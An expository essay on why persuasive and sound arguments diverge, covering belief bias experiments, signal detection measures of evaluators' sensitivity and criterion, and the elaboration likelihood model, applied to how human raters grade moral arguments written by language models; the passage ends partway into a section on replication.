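# Why Persuasive Arguments and Sound Arguments Come Apart, and What This Means for Judging AI Moral Arguments

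## Valid, sound and persuasive arguments, and how each is measured

Logicians ask whether an argument's reasons support its conclusion, while psychologists of persuasion ask whether reading it changes what people think or do. The answers often differ for the same argument, because readers respond to its length, its wording or its author's name, none of which makes the conclusion any truer.

The difference matters in practice wherever people grade arguments. Companies that build large language models (AI systems that write text in reply to written requests) pay evaluators to grade the replies, some of which argue moral questions. An evaluator may give a high grade because the argument is good or because it is appealing. Telling these reasons apart takes some vocabulary from logic and some measurement from psychology.

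### Validity and soundness

In an argument, someone gives one or more statements, the premises, as reasons for another statement, the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. For example, "All judges are tall; Maria is a judge; therefore Maria is tall" is valid whatever Maria's height. Trippas (2013), in *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias*, a doctoral thesis on the psychology of deduction, notes that validity does not depend on an argument's content, so reasoners who let their beliefs about the content affect their judgment of validity show a bias. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true.

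Here is a short moral argument in three versions, all with the same conclusion.

- Sound-looking: Causing animals serious suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong. Testing mascara on rabbits' eyes causes animals serious suffering for a trivial benefit. Therefore testing mascara on rabbits' eyes is wrong.
- Invalid: Causing animals serious suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong. Testing mascara on rabbits' eyes causes animals serious suffering. Therefore testing mascara on rabbits' eyes is wrong.
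- Valid, with a doubtful premise: Using an animal for human benefit is always wrong. Testing mascara on rabbits' eyes uses animals for human benefit. Therefore testing mascara on rabbits' eyes is wrong.

The flaw in the invalid version is easy to miss. Its first premise is that causing suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong, but its second premise doesn't mention the benefit. Someone could accept both premises and still deny the conclusion by arguing that the test protects people from eye injuries. A standard way to expose such a gap is to keep the form and change the subject: "Stealing for a trivial gain is wrong; a father who takes bread for his starving child is stealing; therefore he acts wrongly." Few readers will accept that argument. A charitable reader may supply the missing words and turn the invalid version back into the sound-looking one, so experimenters who plant an invalid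 step have to make sure that no obvious unstated premise repairs it.

The version with the doubtful premise is valid. The premise is doubtful because the word "always" makes it imply that using guide dogs and shearing sheep are wrong, as well as testing mascara on animals. Some defenders of animal rights accept that consequence, but most people do not.

A reader who already opposes mascara testing is somewhat tempted to accept all three. Psychologists call this belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable.

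### Why flaws are easier to establish than soundness

To show that the sound-looking version is sound, someone would have to show that both premises are true. Observation can settle much of the second premise, since veterinarians can examine rabbits for pain. But it can't settle whether a new mascara is a trivial benefit, or whether causing suffering for a trivial benefit is wrong. Careful people disagree about many premises like these and have no agreed way to settle them. Some philosophers deny that moral statements are true or false at all. If they are right, no moral argument is sound in the strict sense.

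Validity alone does not determine whether a reader should accept an argument's conclusion or reject one of its premises. Suppose a reader is certain that using guide dogs is permissible. She can agree that the premise about using animals implies the opposite, and conclude that the premise is false. She has then learned from the argument only that the two beliefs are inconsistent. She will give up the one she holds less firmly, and a reader with different convictions may reasonably give up the other.

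An evaluator can still find many defects in a moral argument without deciding whether its conclusion is right. Here, "flaw" means a defect of this kind. The clearest example is an invalid step. Another is a shift in meaning. "It is wrong to harm the innocent, and rabbits are innocent" first uses "innocent" for those who could have done wrong and did not, then for creatures that cannot do wrong. A committed opponent of animal testing can admit this as readily as a cosmetics manufacturer. A false factual premise is also a flaw. For example, a defender of animal testing might write that laboratories have no other way to detect eye irritants. This is false because laboratories also use cultured corneal tissue, but correcting it does not decide whether animal testing is wrong.

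Omitted considerations are harder to classify. An omission counts as a flaw only if people on both sides would agree that the missing point is relevant. An evaluator may fairly mark down an argument for testing products on rabbits if it mentions protecting customers but leaves out the rabbits, because both sides regard the rabbits as relevant. People often disagree, however, about whether the interests of insects or of people not yet born belong in a given argument.

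A valid argument with a premise that many people doubt, such as the one about using animals, therefore need not contain a flaw in this sense. The evaluator can say that it rests on a contested moral claim without calling that an error. A flaw in an argument also does not refute its conclusion, since the invalid version above has the same conclusion as the sound-looking one.

### Persuasiveness and perceived persuasiveness

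Persuasiveness is how far an argument changes people's attitudes or behaviour. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to read different messages or none, asking for their attitudes afterwards and sometimes beforehand, and comparing the groups. Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing people say an argument is, which researchers can measure with just a rating scale. Health communication researchers, who use such ratings to choose between draft advertisements, call the two actual and perceived message effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* (2023) defines perceived effectiveness as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact, and actual effectiveness as the message's ability to produce the intended effects on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

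Ratings of persuasiveness are easy to collect, but they are a poor guide to which of two messages will persuade more. In a 2018 review, *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness*, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe examined 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The message with the higher rating persuaded more in 58 per cent of the pairs, which did not differ significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was −.05, in effect zero. Some of this failure probably comes from noise in the experiments, since two messages with nearly equal effects can easily come out in the wrong order.

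O'Keefe's finding is compatible with an older result that seems to contradict it. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) pooled 40 correlations between perceived effectiveness and attitude and found an average of .41. Those correlations were across people, whereas O'Keefe compared messages. His 2024 article, *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses*, is about the mistake of drawing conclusions about messages from data about people.

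People's ratings of messages can correlate with how far their attitudes move and still fail to identify the more effective message. In an invented example, three people rate message A 3, 5 and 7 out of 7 and move towards its conclusion by 1, 3 and 5 points on a hundred-point attitude scale. Three others rate message B 2, 4 and 6 and move by 2, 4 and 6 points. Across all six people, the correlation between rating and movement is about .83, so people who gave higher ratings generally moved more. But A has the higher average rating (5 against 4) and B has the larger average effect (4 points against 3), so a campaign manager who relied on the ratings would choose the less effective message.

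O'Keefe has suggested that the correlation between people is usually positive because a reader's rating mostly reflects the attitude they already had. For example, a smoker who is already planning to quit finds an anti-smoking advertisement convincing, and a contented smoker finds it silly. Six months later the first has quit and the second has not, but this could happen even if the advertisement affected neither of them.

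Researchers still disagree about whether self-reported persuasiveness is a good measure. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), a study of advertisements tailored to individual readers, used this measure and defended it by citing recent randomised trials. In one of these, 1,514 American adolescents watched either vaping-prevention advertisements or neutral videos over three weeks. They rated the advertisements as more effective than the neutral videos, and those who had watched the advertisements were less open to vaping at the end. This supports the measure, but the comparison was an easy one, between a professional campaign and plain text on a screen. The trial also compared two sets of campaign advertisements. The adolescents rated the set on health harms higher than the set on addiction, but the two groups finished with no statistically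 detectable difference in their openness to vaping. Comparing two polished arguments is more like comparing these two campaigns, so the argument that people rate higher may not be the one that changes more minds.

Professional experience does not seem to help much either. In a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and their co-authors asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict which of 172 political messages would persuade. Both groups did barely better than chance, according to the AlphaGalileo press notice *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*.

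People's ratings of a persuader can also fall without a matching fall in how far their attitudes move. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 participants each had four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received readings of the participant's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. Halfway through, the experimenter told participants about these readings. Ratings of persuasiveness were lower afterwards, but the movement of attitudes towards the chatbot's position showed no comparable drop. The study is small, and because the announcement always came at the midpoint, tiredness or familiarity could account for the lower ratings.

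Measured attitudes are a much better guide to persuasiveness than ratings. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* summarises another analysis by O'Keefe, this time of 317 studies that compared two messages on several outcomes. Where a study recorded both attitudes and behaviour, the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 82 per cent of comparisons (49 of 60). For intentions and behaviour the figure was 94 per cent (102 of 109). Researchers can therefore measure how persuasive an argument is by comparing readers' attitudes across groups, without always having to track their behaviour.

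None of this measures whether the argument is good. Psychologists of persuasion often label arguments "strong" or "weak" according to how favourable readers' thoughts are, which again measures appeal. To find out whether people can recognise a good argument, researchers have to show them both good and flawed arguments and record their judgements.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Suppose an evaluator reads 100 good moral arguments and 100 flawed ones, and accepts 80 of the good ones and 40 of the flawed ones. She is right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70 per cent, but that figure depends on both her ability to tell good arguments from flawed ones and her general readiness to call an argument good.

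Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from the response criterion. Researchers first used it to study perception and memory, and more recently to study reasoning. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, set out the version that applies here. Each argument gives the evaluator some impression of strength. These impressions vary around a higher average for good arguments than for flawed ones, forming two overlapping bell curves. The evaluator accepts an argument when the impression exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

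Both come from the hit rate H, the share of good arguments she accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of flawed arguments she accepts.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 0.50 gives 0, higher proportions give positive numbers, and lower ones give negative numbers. For this evaluator, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.40) is about −0.25, so her d′ is about 1.1 and her c about −0.29. A d′ of 0 would mean she could not tell good arguments from flawed ones. With a d′ of 1.1, she would find the good argument stronger in about 78 of 100 side-by-side comparisons of a good and a flawed one. Her negative c means she leans towards accepting arguments.

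Other evaluators show why both numbers are necessary.

| Evaluator | Good arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described above | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| A stricter one | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| A very lenient one | 95% | 70% | 1.1 | −1.08 |
| An undiscerning one | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

The very lenient and the undiscerning evaluator both accept 70 per cent of the flawed arguments, so a supervisor can't tell them apart by counting only those mistakes. The lenient evaluator notices the difference between good and flawed arguments, but her cut-off for accepting them is too low. Her supervisor can tell her how common flawed arguments are, penalise wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections, or require her to write down her reason before she accepts. If this moves her cut-off to the neutral point, she will accept about 71 per cent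 of good arguments and 29 per cent of flawed ones.

The same measures do not help the undiscerning evaluator. If she becomes stricter until she accepts only 29 per cent of the flawed arguments, she will also accept only 29 per cent of the good ones. Nor will a majority vote among many people like her help, because the majority has no more information than its members. She needs more time, instruction or a tool that points out suspect steps, so that she can notice what she currently misses, or a different evaluator has to replace her. Anyone who assesses a training course needs to make the same distinction, because people who accept fewer flawed arguments afterwards may only have become more suspicious of all arguments.

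The two formulas assume that the bell curves for good and flawed arguments are equally wide. Trippas and colleagues warn that data often violate this assumption. They recommend that experimenters ask for a confidence rating with every verdict, from which they can estimate s, the width of the curve for flawed arguments divided by the width of the curve for good ones. A corrected sensitivity follows:

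d<sub>a</sub> = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

When s is 1, this equals d′. With an s of 0.8, the evaluator who accepts 80 per cent of good and 40 per cent of flawed arguments would have a sensitivity of about 1.15, so the correction is small in her case. Simply subtracting one raw acceptance rate from another is more misleading. Trippas and colleagues cite simulations by Evan Heit and Caren Rotello in which analyses of that kind too often showed effects that did not exist.

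Trippas and colleagues asked psychology undergraduates to judge the validity of 64 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how categories relate. The students were told to take the premises as true, so they only had to check the logic. The 38 who read the syllogisms in an ordinary typeface had an average sensitivity of 0.92, which corresponds to ranking a valid argument above an invalid one 74 per cent of the time.

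In that experiment, logic alone determined which answers were correct. Researchers who use moral arguments have no such standard, so they usually write arguments, plant a known flaw in some of them, and count the rest as good. "Good" then means only that they know of no flaw. If one of those arguments has a flaw the researchers missed, an evaluator who notices it and rejects the argument loses a hit, which lowers her d′.

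## Believable conclusions and the judgement of validity

Psychologists usually study belief bias with syllogisms, because an experimenter can make the conclusions more or less plausible without changing which arguments are valid. Most later studies have copied the design of three experiments reported by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Every participant judged both valid and invalid arguments, and each kind included some conclusions that most people believe and some that most people doubt.

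### The 1983 experiments

One set of their materials was about cigarettes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive. |

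The four arguments combine two pairs of premises with two conclusions. If some addictive things are inexpensive and no cigarettes are, then those addictive things can't be cigarettes, so the argument at the top left is valid. The argument below it has the same true conclusion, but its premises allow that every addictive thing is an expensive cigarette. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form: "No dogs are cats; some animals are cats; so some dogs are not animals."

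In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates read the premises inside passages of about 80 words, written like short articles on current affairs. They had to assume that everything in the passage was true and answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Each participant judged one argument of each kind, on four different topics. The table gives the percentage of participants who accepted each kind of argument in each of the three experiments. The last row gives the average, weighted by the number of participants in each experiment.

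| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Average | 120 | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

In the first experiment, participants who agreed with the conclusion accepted the invalid argument exactly as often as the valid one. Evans and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. In the second experiment, one group saw the premises without the passage and another did not have to explain its answers. In the third, the instructions stressed logical necessity and repeated the point at the end. The bias persisted despite these changes. Participants in the third experiment gave the right answer 97 per cent of the time when logic and belief agreed and 43 per cent of the time when they conflicted.

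Forty-eight participants thought aloud while judging arguments. When they mentioned only the conclusion and neither premise, they accepted 73 per cent of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. When they began with the premises and worked towards the conclusion, they still accepted 54 per cent. Working forwards helped more with valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. Participants wrongly rejected 70 per cent of these when they mentioned only the conclusion, and 30 per cent when they began with the premises.

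### From acceptance rates to sensitivity and criterion

For decades researchers summarised such data with three indices, which Trippas and colleagues set out in their typeface study. Here they are with the average rates, where V and I stand for valid and invalid and B and U for believable and unbelievable:

logic index = VB + VU − IB − IU = 89 + 56 − 71 − 10 = 64

belief index = VB + IB − VU − IU = 89 + 71 − 56 − 10 = 94

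interaction index = VU + IB − VB − IU = 56 + 71 − 89 − 10 = 28

The logic and belief indices each add two differences, so halving them gives the average effects. Participants accepted valid arguments 32 percentage points more often than invalid ones, and believable conclusions 47 points more often than unbelievable ones, so belief had a larger effect than logic in these experiments. The interaction index measures how much the effect of validity depended on believability. Participants accepted valid arguments 46 points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable (56% against 10%), but only 18 points more often when it was believable (89% against 71%).

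Most theorists took the interaction to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept an agreeable conclusion uncritically and check the logic only when they disagree. Their thinking-aloud records gave this little support, because participants went from the conclusion to the premises almost as often for believable conclusions (27 per cent) as for unbelievable ones (31 per cent). They also suggested that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The premises of the invalid cigarette argument don't contradict its conclusion, and a participant who finds no contradiction may judge the argument by whether they believe the conclusion. According to a later theory, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true, and only people who find the conclusion hard to believe look for a second situation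 that would refute it.

The same acceptance rates give a d′ and a c for each belief condition.

| Conclusion | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 0.67 | −0.89 |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 1.43 | +0.57 |

The criterion moves from very lenient to fairly strict. Sensitivity also differs, and on these figures participants were about twice as good at telling valid from invalid arguments when they doubted the conclusion. But the calculation treats 120 people as one person and assumes equally wide bell curves.

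### Does belief change the reasoning or only the criterion?

In 2010 the psychologists Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued that many theories of belief bias were explaining an effect that did not exist. They objected to the interaction index because it compares raw gaps between hit rates and false-alarm rates. That comparison makes sense only if both rates rise by equal amounts as a person becomes more lenient, and signal detection theory predicts that they don't.

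A hypothetical evaluator has a d′ of exactly 1, whatever the conclusion. She is neutral towards conclusions she doubts (c = 0), so she accepts 69 per cent of the valid arguments for them and 31 per cent of the invalid ones. Her criterion is lenient for conclusions she believes (c = −1), so she accepts 93 per cent of the valid arguments and 69 per cent of the invalid ones. Her interaction index is 69 + 69 − 93 − 31 = 14, which looks like better reasoning about doubtful conclusions, although her sensitivity has not changed. The gap between the two rates is smaller for believable conclusions because her hit rate is already close to 100 per cent. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* that larger samples only make the mistaken inference look more secure.

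Dube and his co-authors asked participants how confident they were in each verdict. A researcher can use these ratings to work out the hit and false-alarm rates a person would have had with a stricter or more lenient criterion. Counting only "very sure valid" as acceptance gives one pair of rates, counting "sure valid" as well gives another, and so on. A graph of these pairs is a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The ROCs in their data were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along the same curve. Dube and his co-authors concluded that participants told valid from invalid arguments equally well in both conditions, but were more willing to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion.

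Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied with a different model, in which belief affects both sensitivity and response bias. Dube and his co-authors answered that this model fitted the data better only because it was more flexible. Kellen and Dube then both worked on the 2018 article, a meta-analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants.

Earlier analyses often pooled participants, which distorts estimates of sensitivity (d′) when people have different criteria. In one of the article's examples, two people both have a d′ of 1. The cautious one accepts 31 per cent of valid arguments and 7 per cent of invalid ones, and the lenient one accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Their average rates, 57 and 28 per cent, give a d′ of only 0.76. Trippas and colleagues therefore fitted a hierarchical model to the individual answers. It gives each person, each form of syllogism and each study its own values,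 but assumes that these values cluster around common averages, so that a few answers from one person do not produce an extreme estimate.

They estimated average sensitivity, corrected for unequal curves, at 0.62 for believable conclusions (95 per cent interval 0.46 to 0.78) and 0.67 for unbelievable ones (0.52 to 0.83). These intervals are consistent with a modest difference, but not with one as large as the 1983 rates imply. The two bell curves were also about equally wide. Researchers can therefore usually do without the confidence ratings that the typeface study recommended, if the analysis allows for differences between people and between syllogisms.

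However, a change of criterion alone would produce the 1983 results only if the curve for valid arguments were about 1.7 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones, and the ratio in the meta-analysis was 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. Pooling responses across participants may account for some of the difference, since each participant in the first two 1983 experiments judged only one argument of each kind. Belief may also have affected sensitivity in that sample. *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes a 2013 study by Trippas and others in which belief affected accuracy as well as response bias, but only when the syllogisms were complex, there was no time limit and the participants had higher cognitive ability.

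Another way to remove response bias is to have people choose which of two syllogisms is valid, because a general tendency to say "valid" doesn't help them choose. Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found no belief bias in two experiments that showed both syllogisms at once. In a third, where participants could see only one set of premises at a time, they were more accurate when the conclusions were unbelievable. Two further experiments found the same effect, which differed between more and less able reasoners. So belief can change how well people reason, at least for some people and some ways of presenting an argument, but it more consistently affects how readily they call an argument valid.

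### A lower criterion or a stronger impression?

"Readiness to accept" can mean two things. An evaluator who believes the conclusion may lower her criterion for accepting the argument, or she may keep the same criterion but find the argument stronger, whether or not it is valid. In signal detection terms, either the cut-off moves to the left or both bell curves move to the right. Both produce the same yes-or-no answers, because what she accepts depends only on the position of the cut-off relative to the curves.

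The two explanations predict different choices when an evaluator compares two arguments, as people do when they compare two replies from a language model. Suppose one is a good argument for a conclusion she doubts and the other is a flawed argument for a conclusion she believes. If belief only lowers her criterion for accepting an argument, the good argument will still usually seem stronger to her, and with a d′ of 1 she will pick it about 76 times in 100. If belief makes an argument seem stronger, the 1983 acceptance rates imply that she will pick the flawed one about 61 times in 100.

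Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to find out whether belief makes arguments seem stronger or lowers the amount of evidence people require. In one experiment, 38 students judged a mixture of believable and unbelievable conclusions. In another, 40 students saw only believable conclusions and 39 saw only unbelievable ones. The premises contained a nonsense word ("No beers are krabbers") so that they would be neither believable nor unbelievable themselves. Stephens and her co-authors reasoned that if belief makes arguments seem stronger, each group would adjust its standard for accepting an argument to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups would accept equal numbers. The group with believable conclusions accepted more. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, concluded that people require less evidence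 for a conclusion they believe.

This evidence is good but not decisive, because the prediction depends on each group adapting its criterion to its own arguments. All the students first solved four practice problems with abstract content, such as "All M are P", and could have set a criterion there and kept it. In that case, a group whose arguments seemed stronger would also have accepted more of them.

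### Political conclusions

Nobody has much at stake in whether some addictive things are not cigarettes. Political conclusions are closer to moral ones, because people care about them and disagree. Two invented arguments show how a researcher can use them:

- All policies that reduce poverty help children. A higher minimum wage helps children. So a higher minimum wage reduces poverty.
- All policies that reduce poverty help children. Lower income tax helps children. So lower income tax reduces poverty.

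Both arguments are invalid because a policy could help children in some other way. A reader who notices the mistake in only one is responding to something other than logic.

In three studies, Anup Gampa, Sean Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, gave liberals and conservatives syllogisms with politically liberal and conservative conclusions. Both groups tended to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion fit their politics, and each was better at spotting flawed arguments for the other side's conclusions. Aspernäs, Erlandsson and Nilsson (2022), in *Motivated Formal Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in Sweden, where people judged more political syllogisms correctly when the right answer suited their own side.

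A change of criterion would be enough to produce these results, even if people reason no more carefully about their opponents' arguments than about their own side's. The invented evaluator with a constant d′ of 1 rejects 69 per cent of invalid arguments when she doubts the conclusion and only 31 per cent when she believes it, so she looks much better at spotting her opponents' mistakes. But she also wrongly rejects 31 per cent of valid arguments when she doubts the conclusion, compared with 7 per cent when she believes it. A study has to report how often people accept invalid arguments and how often they reject valid ones before anyone can conclude that partisans scrutinise the other side more skilfully.

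A panel's errors are harder to correct when every evaluator already agrees with the conclusion, because they all lean the same way and adding more members who share their opinion doesn't help. If the conclusion divides the panel, liberal and conservative members will lean in opposite directions, and their errors partly cancel.

### When it is reasonable to use prior belief

Some psychologists think the word "bias" is unfair. Outside the laboratory, people rarely have to suppose that strange premises are true and report what follows. They want to know whether to believe the conclusion, so it would be foolish to ignore what they already know.

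In *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation*, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford (2007) developed this defence for arguments that textbooks list as fallacies. They treat an argument as evidence and measure its strength by how far it should change a reader's degree of belief. They calculate this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds the reader first gave the conclusion by how many times as likely the evidence is if the conclusion is true as it is if the conclusion is false.

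"Nobody has found that this drug is harmful, so it is safe" is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks usually warn against. Suppose researchers have run a trial that would miss a harmful drug 10 per cent of the time and clear a safe one 95 per cent of the time. A clean result is then 9.5 times as likely if the drug is safe as if it is harmful. A reader who was 50 per cent confident that the drug is safe should now be about 90 per cent confident, and one who started at 10 per cent should be about 51 per cent confident. Neither has made a mistake, although they disagree. "Nobody has shown that ghosts don't exist, so they do" has the same form but almost no force, because nobody would have shown this whether or not ghosts exist. On this account, a reader needs to know an argument's content to judge how convinced she should be, and she may also use her prior beliefs.

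*What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* applies a related idea to arguments with "if". If someone is 80 per cent sure that it is raining and 90 per cent sure that the match will be off if it rains, then to be consistent she must be between 72 and 92 per cent sure that it will be off. For most types of argument, people's answers fell within such limits more often than chance would produce, whether or not the premises were believable. Answers outside the limits came mostly from people being too unsure about arguments with unbelievable premises.

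None of this excuses misjudging whether the conclusion follows. Participants in the 1983 experiments had to answer only that question, and their beliefs about cigarettes had no bearing on it. A reader may be right to believe the conclusion of the invalid cigarette argument, but the argument gives her no reason to.

The error also misleads a reader who cares only about the truth. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of a conclusion and then reads an argument that gives her no new evidence. She should stay at 80 per cent. If she thinks the argument is strong because she agrees with its conclusion, and treats it as evidence four times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false, she will end up 94 per cent sure, because she has counted her own opinion twice. An evaluator who grades arguments this way will give high marks to a flawed argument for something she already believed, and those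 marks will look like independent support for it.

A reader can learn more about an argument's validity from disbelieving its conclusion than from believing it. If she is sure that the premises are true and the conclusion is false, she can infer that the argument is invalid, and she is right to look for the bad step. If she is sure that the premises and the conclusion are all true, the argument may still be invalid. For example, "No dogs are cats; some animals are cats; so some dogs are brown" has true premises and a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

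## Two routes to persuasion and how argument quality was manipulated

Participants in belief bias experiments have to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but readers of a newspaper column or a campaign leaflet can accept or reject its conclusion without examining the argument. The best-known theory of when people examine arguments is the elaboration likelihood model, which the American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980. Their experiments suggest that when people have a stake in an issue, strong arguments persuade them and weak ones don't. However, "strong" did not mean sound in these experiments, so the results don't show that human evaluators favor sound arguments.

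### From motivation and ability to arguments or cues

Elaboration is the amount of thought a person gives to the content of a message. A reader who elaborates a lot reads closely, compares the argument with what she already knows and thinks of objections. A reader who elaborates very little may take in only the headline and the author's name. Most reading falls between these extremes.

Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* lists the main influences on each. People are more motivated when an issue affects them personally or when they generally enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on how much the reader knows about the subject and whether anything distracts her. To study distraction, researchers have added static or beeps to a recording or asked listeners to watch flashing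 lights while it played.

When elaboration is high, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. The outcome depends on whether the reader's own thoughts about the message are mostly favourable. Those thoughts are usually favourable if she already agreed with the message's position, but good arguments can also produce favourable thoughts in someone who disagreed at first.

When elaboration is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route. The reader relies on a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right" or "if most people believe it, it is probably true". An expert's name or an applauding audience can prompt her to use such a rule. These features are cues, because they influence her judgement without being part of the argument.

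Suppose a famous economist writes an article supporting a government proposal to raise the retirement age next year. A nurse of 60 has good reason to look for gaps in the argument. A student of 20 who skims the article on a crowded bus is more likely to rely on the economist's reputation. Petty and Cacioppo claim only that arguments have more influence and cues have less as elaboration increases, so the economist's reputation may still affect the nurse, and the arguments may still affect the student.

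The social psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, at about the same time. Her "systematic" processing corresponds roughly to the central route and her "heuristic" processing to the peripheral one. The main difference, according to O'Keefe, is that Chaiken does not assume a trade-off between them. A reader can both examine the arguments and apply a simple rule, and the effects may add up or influence each other. Petty and Cacioppo's theory therefore implies that making evaluators think harder should weaken the influence of an author's name, whereas Chaiken's allows the name to keep influencing evaluators who read carefully.

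O'Keefe argues that using simple rules is often rational. Nobody can think hard about everything, and it would be a mistake to give as much thought to choosing a chocolate bar as to choosing a career. Simple rules sometimes lead people astray, but so does careful reading. This is a good defence of the student on the bus, who only wants to know what to think about pensions, but a weaker one of an evaluator who has to grade the economist's argument, because even excellent economists sometimes argue badly for true conclusions.

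### The exam experiment

Chaiken (1980) reported an early test of these ideas. Students with a stake in the issue changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Students without a stake responded to the speaker's likability and not to the number of arguments. Petty and his co-authors pointed out that the number of arguments might itself be a cue, because a listener can notice that a speaker has a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them. They designed an experiment that varied the quality of the arguments and kept the number the same.

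Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, told 145 students at the University of Missouri that their university was reviewing its policies. The students thought they were rating recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Over headphones, each heard a man argue that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. The recordings and the background story varied in three ways, making eight groups of about 18 students.

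- Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and half that they would take effect in ten years, long after they had left.
- Half believed that the statement came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and half that it came from a class at a local high school.
- Half heard eight strong arguments, with statistics and other data. One was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The other half heard eight weak arguments, which relied more on quotations, opinions and examples. One was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

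The students then rated the exam proposal. The table gives their average attitudes in standard deviations, with higher numbers being more favourable. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Arguments | Supposed source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong | High school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak | Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
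| Weak | High school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, those who heard strong arguments were about 1.1 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who heard weak ones. The Carnegie Commission's name made a difference of only about 0.1. Among students who would never take it, argument quality made a difference of about 0.3 and the name a difference of about 0.7. The effects of argument quality and source both differed significantly between the two groups, though the difference for source was only just significant.

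Students who would never take the exam still seemed to respond somewhat to the quality of the arguments. When they thought a high school class had written the statement, they averaged −0.12 after strong arguments and −0.64 after weak ones, though with so few students this difference could be chance. Argument quality also affected what listeners thought of the source. On an 11-point scale, students rated the author's qualifications 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The ratings for the Carnegie Commission and the school class were much closer, at 6.8 and 5.7.

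Students who recalled more of the arguments were no more likely to agree. Students recalled about four of the eight strong arguments and three of the weak ones, and those who expected to take the exam recalled no more than the others. Petty and colleagues concluded that agreement depended on how listeners evaluated the arguments.

The experiment used one topic and one recording of each kind of message, so the result could have come from something peculiar to those texts. But Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. The arguments for a product had more influence on students who were involved with it, and endorsements by sports celebrities had more influence on those who were not.

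### The replication dispute

The main attempts to replicate this work have concerned a related 1983 experiment, in which Cacioppo, Petty and Katherine Morris compared people who enjoy thinking with people who don't. They reported that argument strength mattered more to people who enjoy thinking. *Many Labs 3* (2016) retested ten known findings, including this one, with students from 20 university participant pools to see whether results change during the semester.

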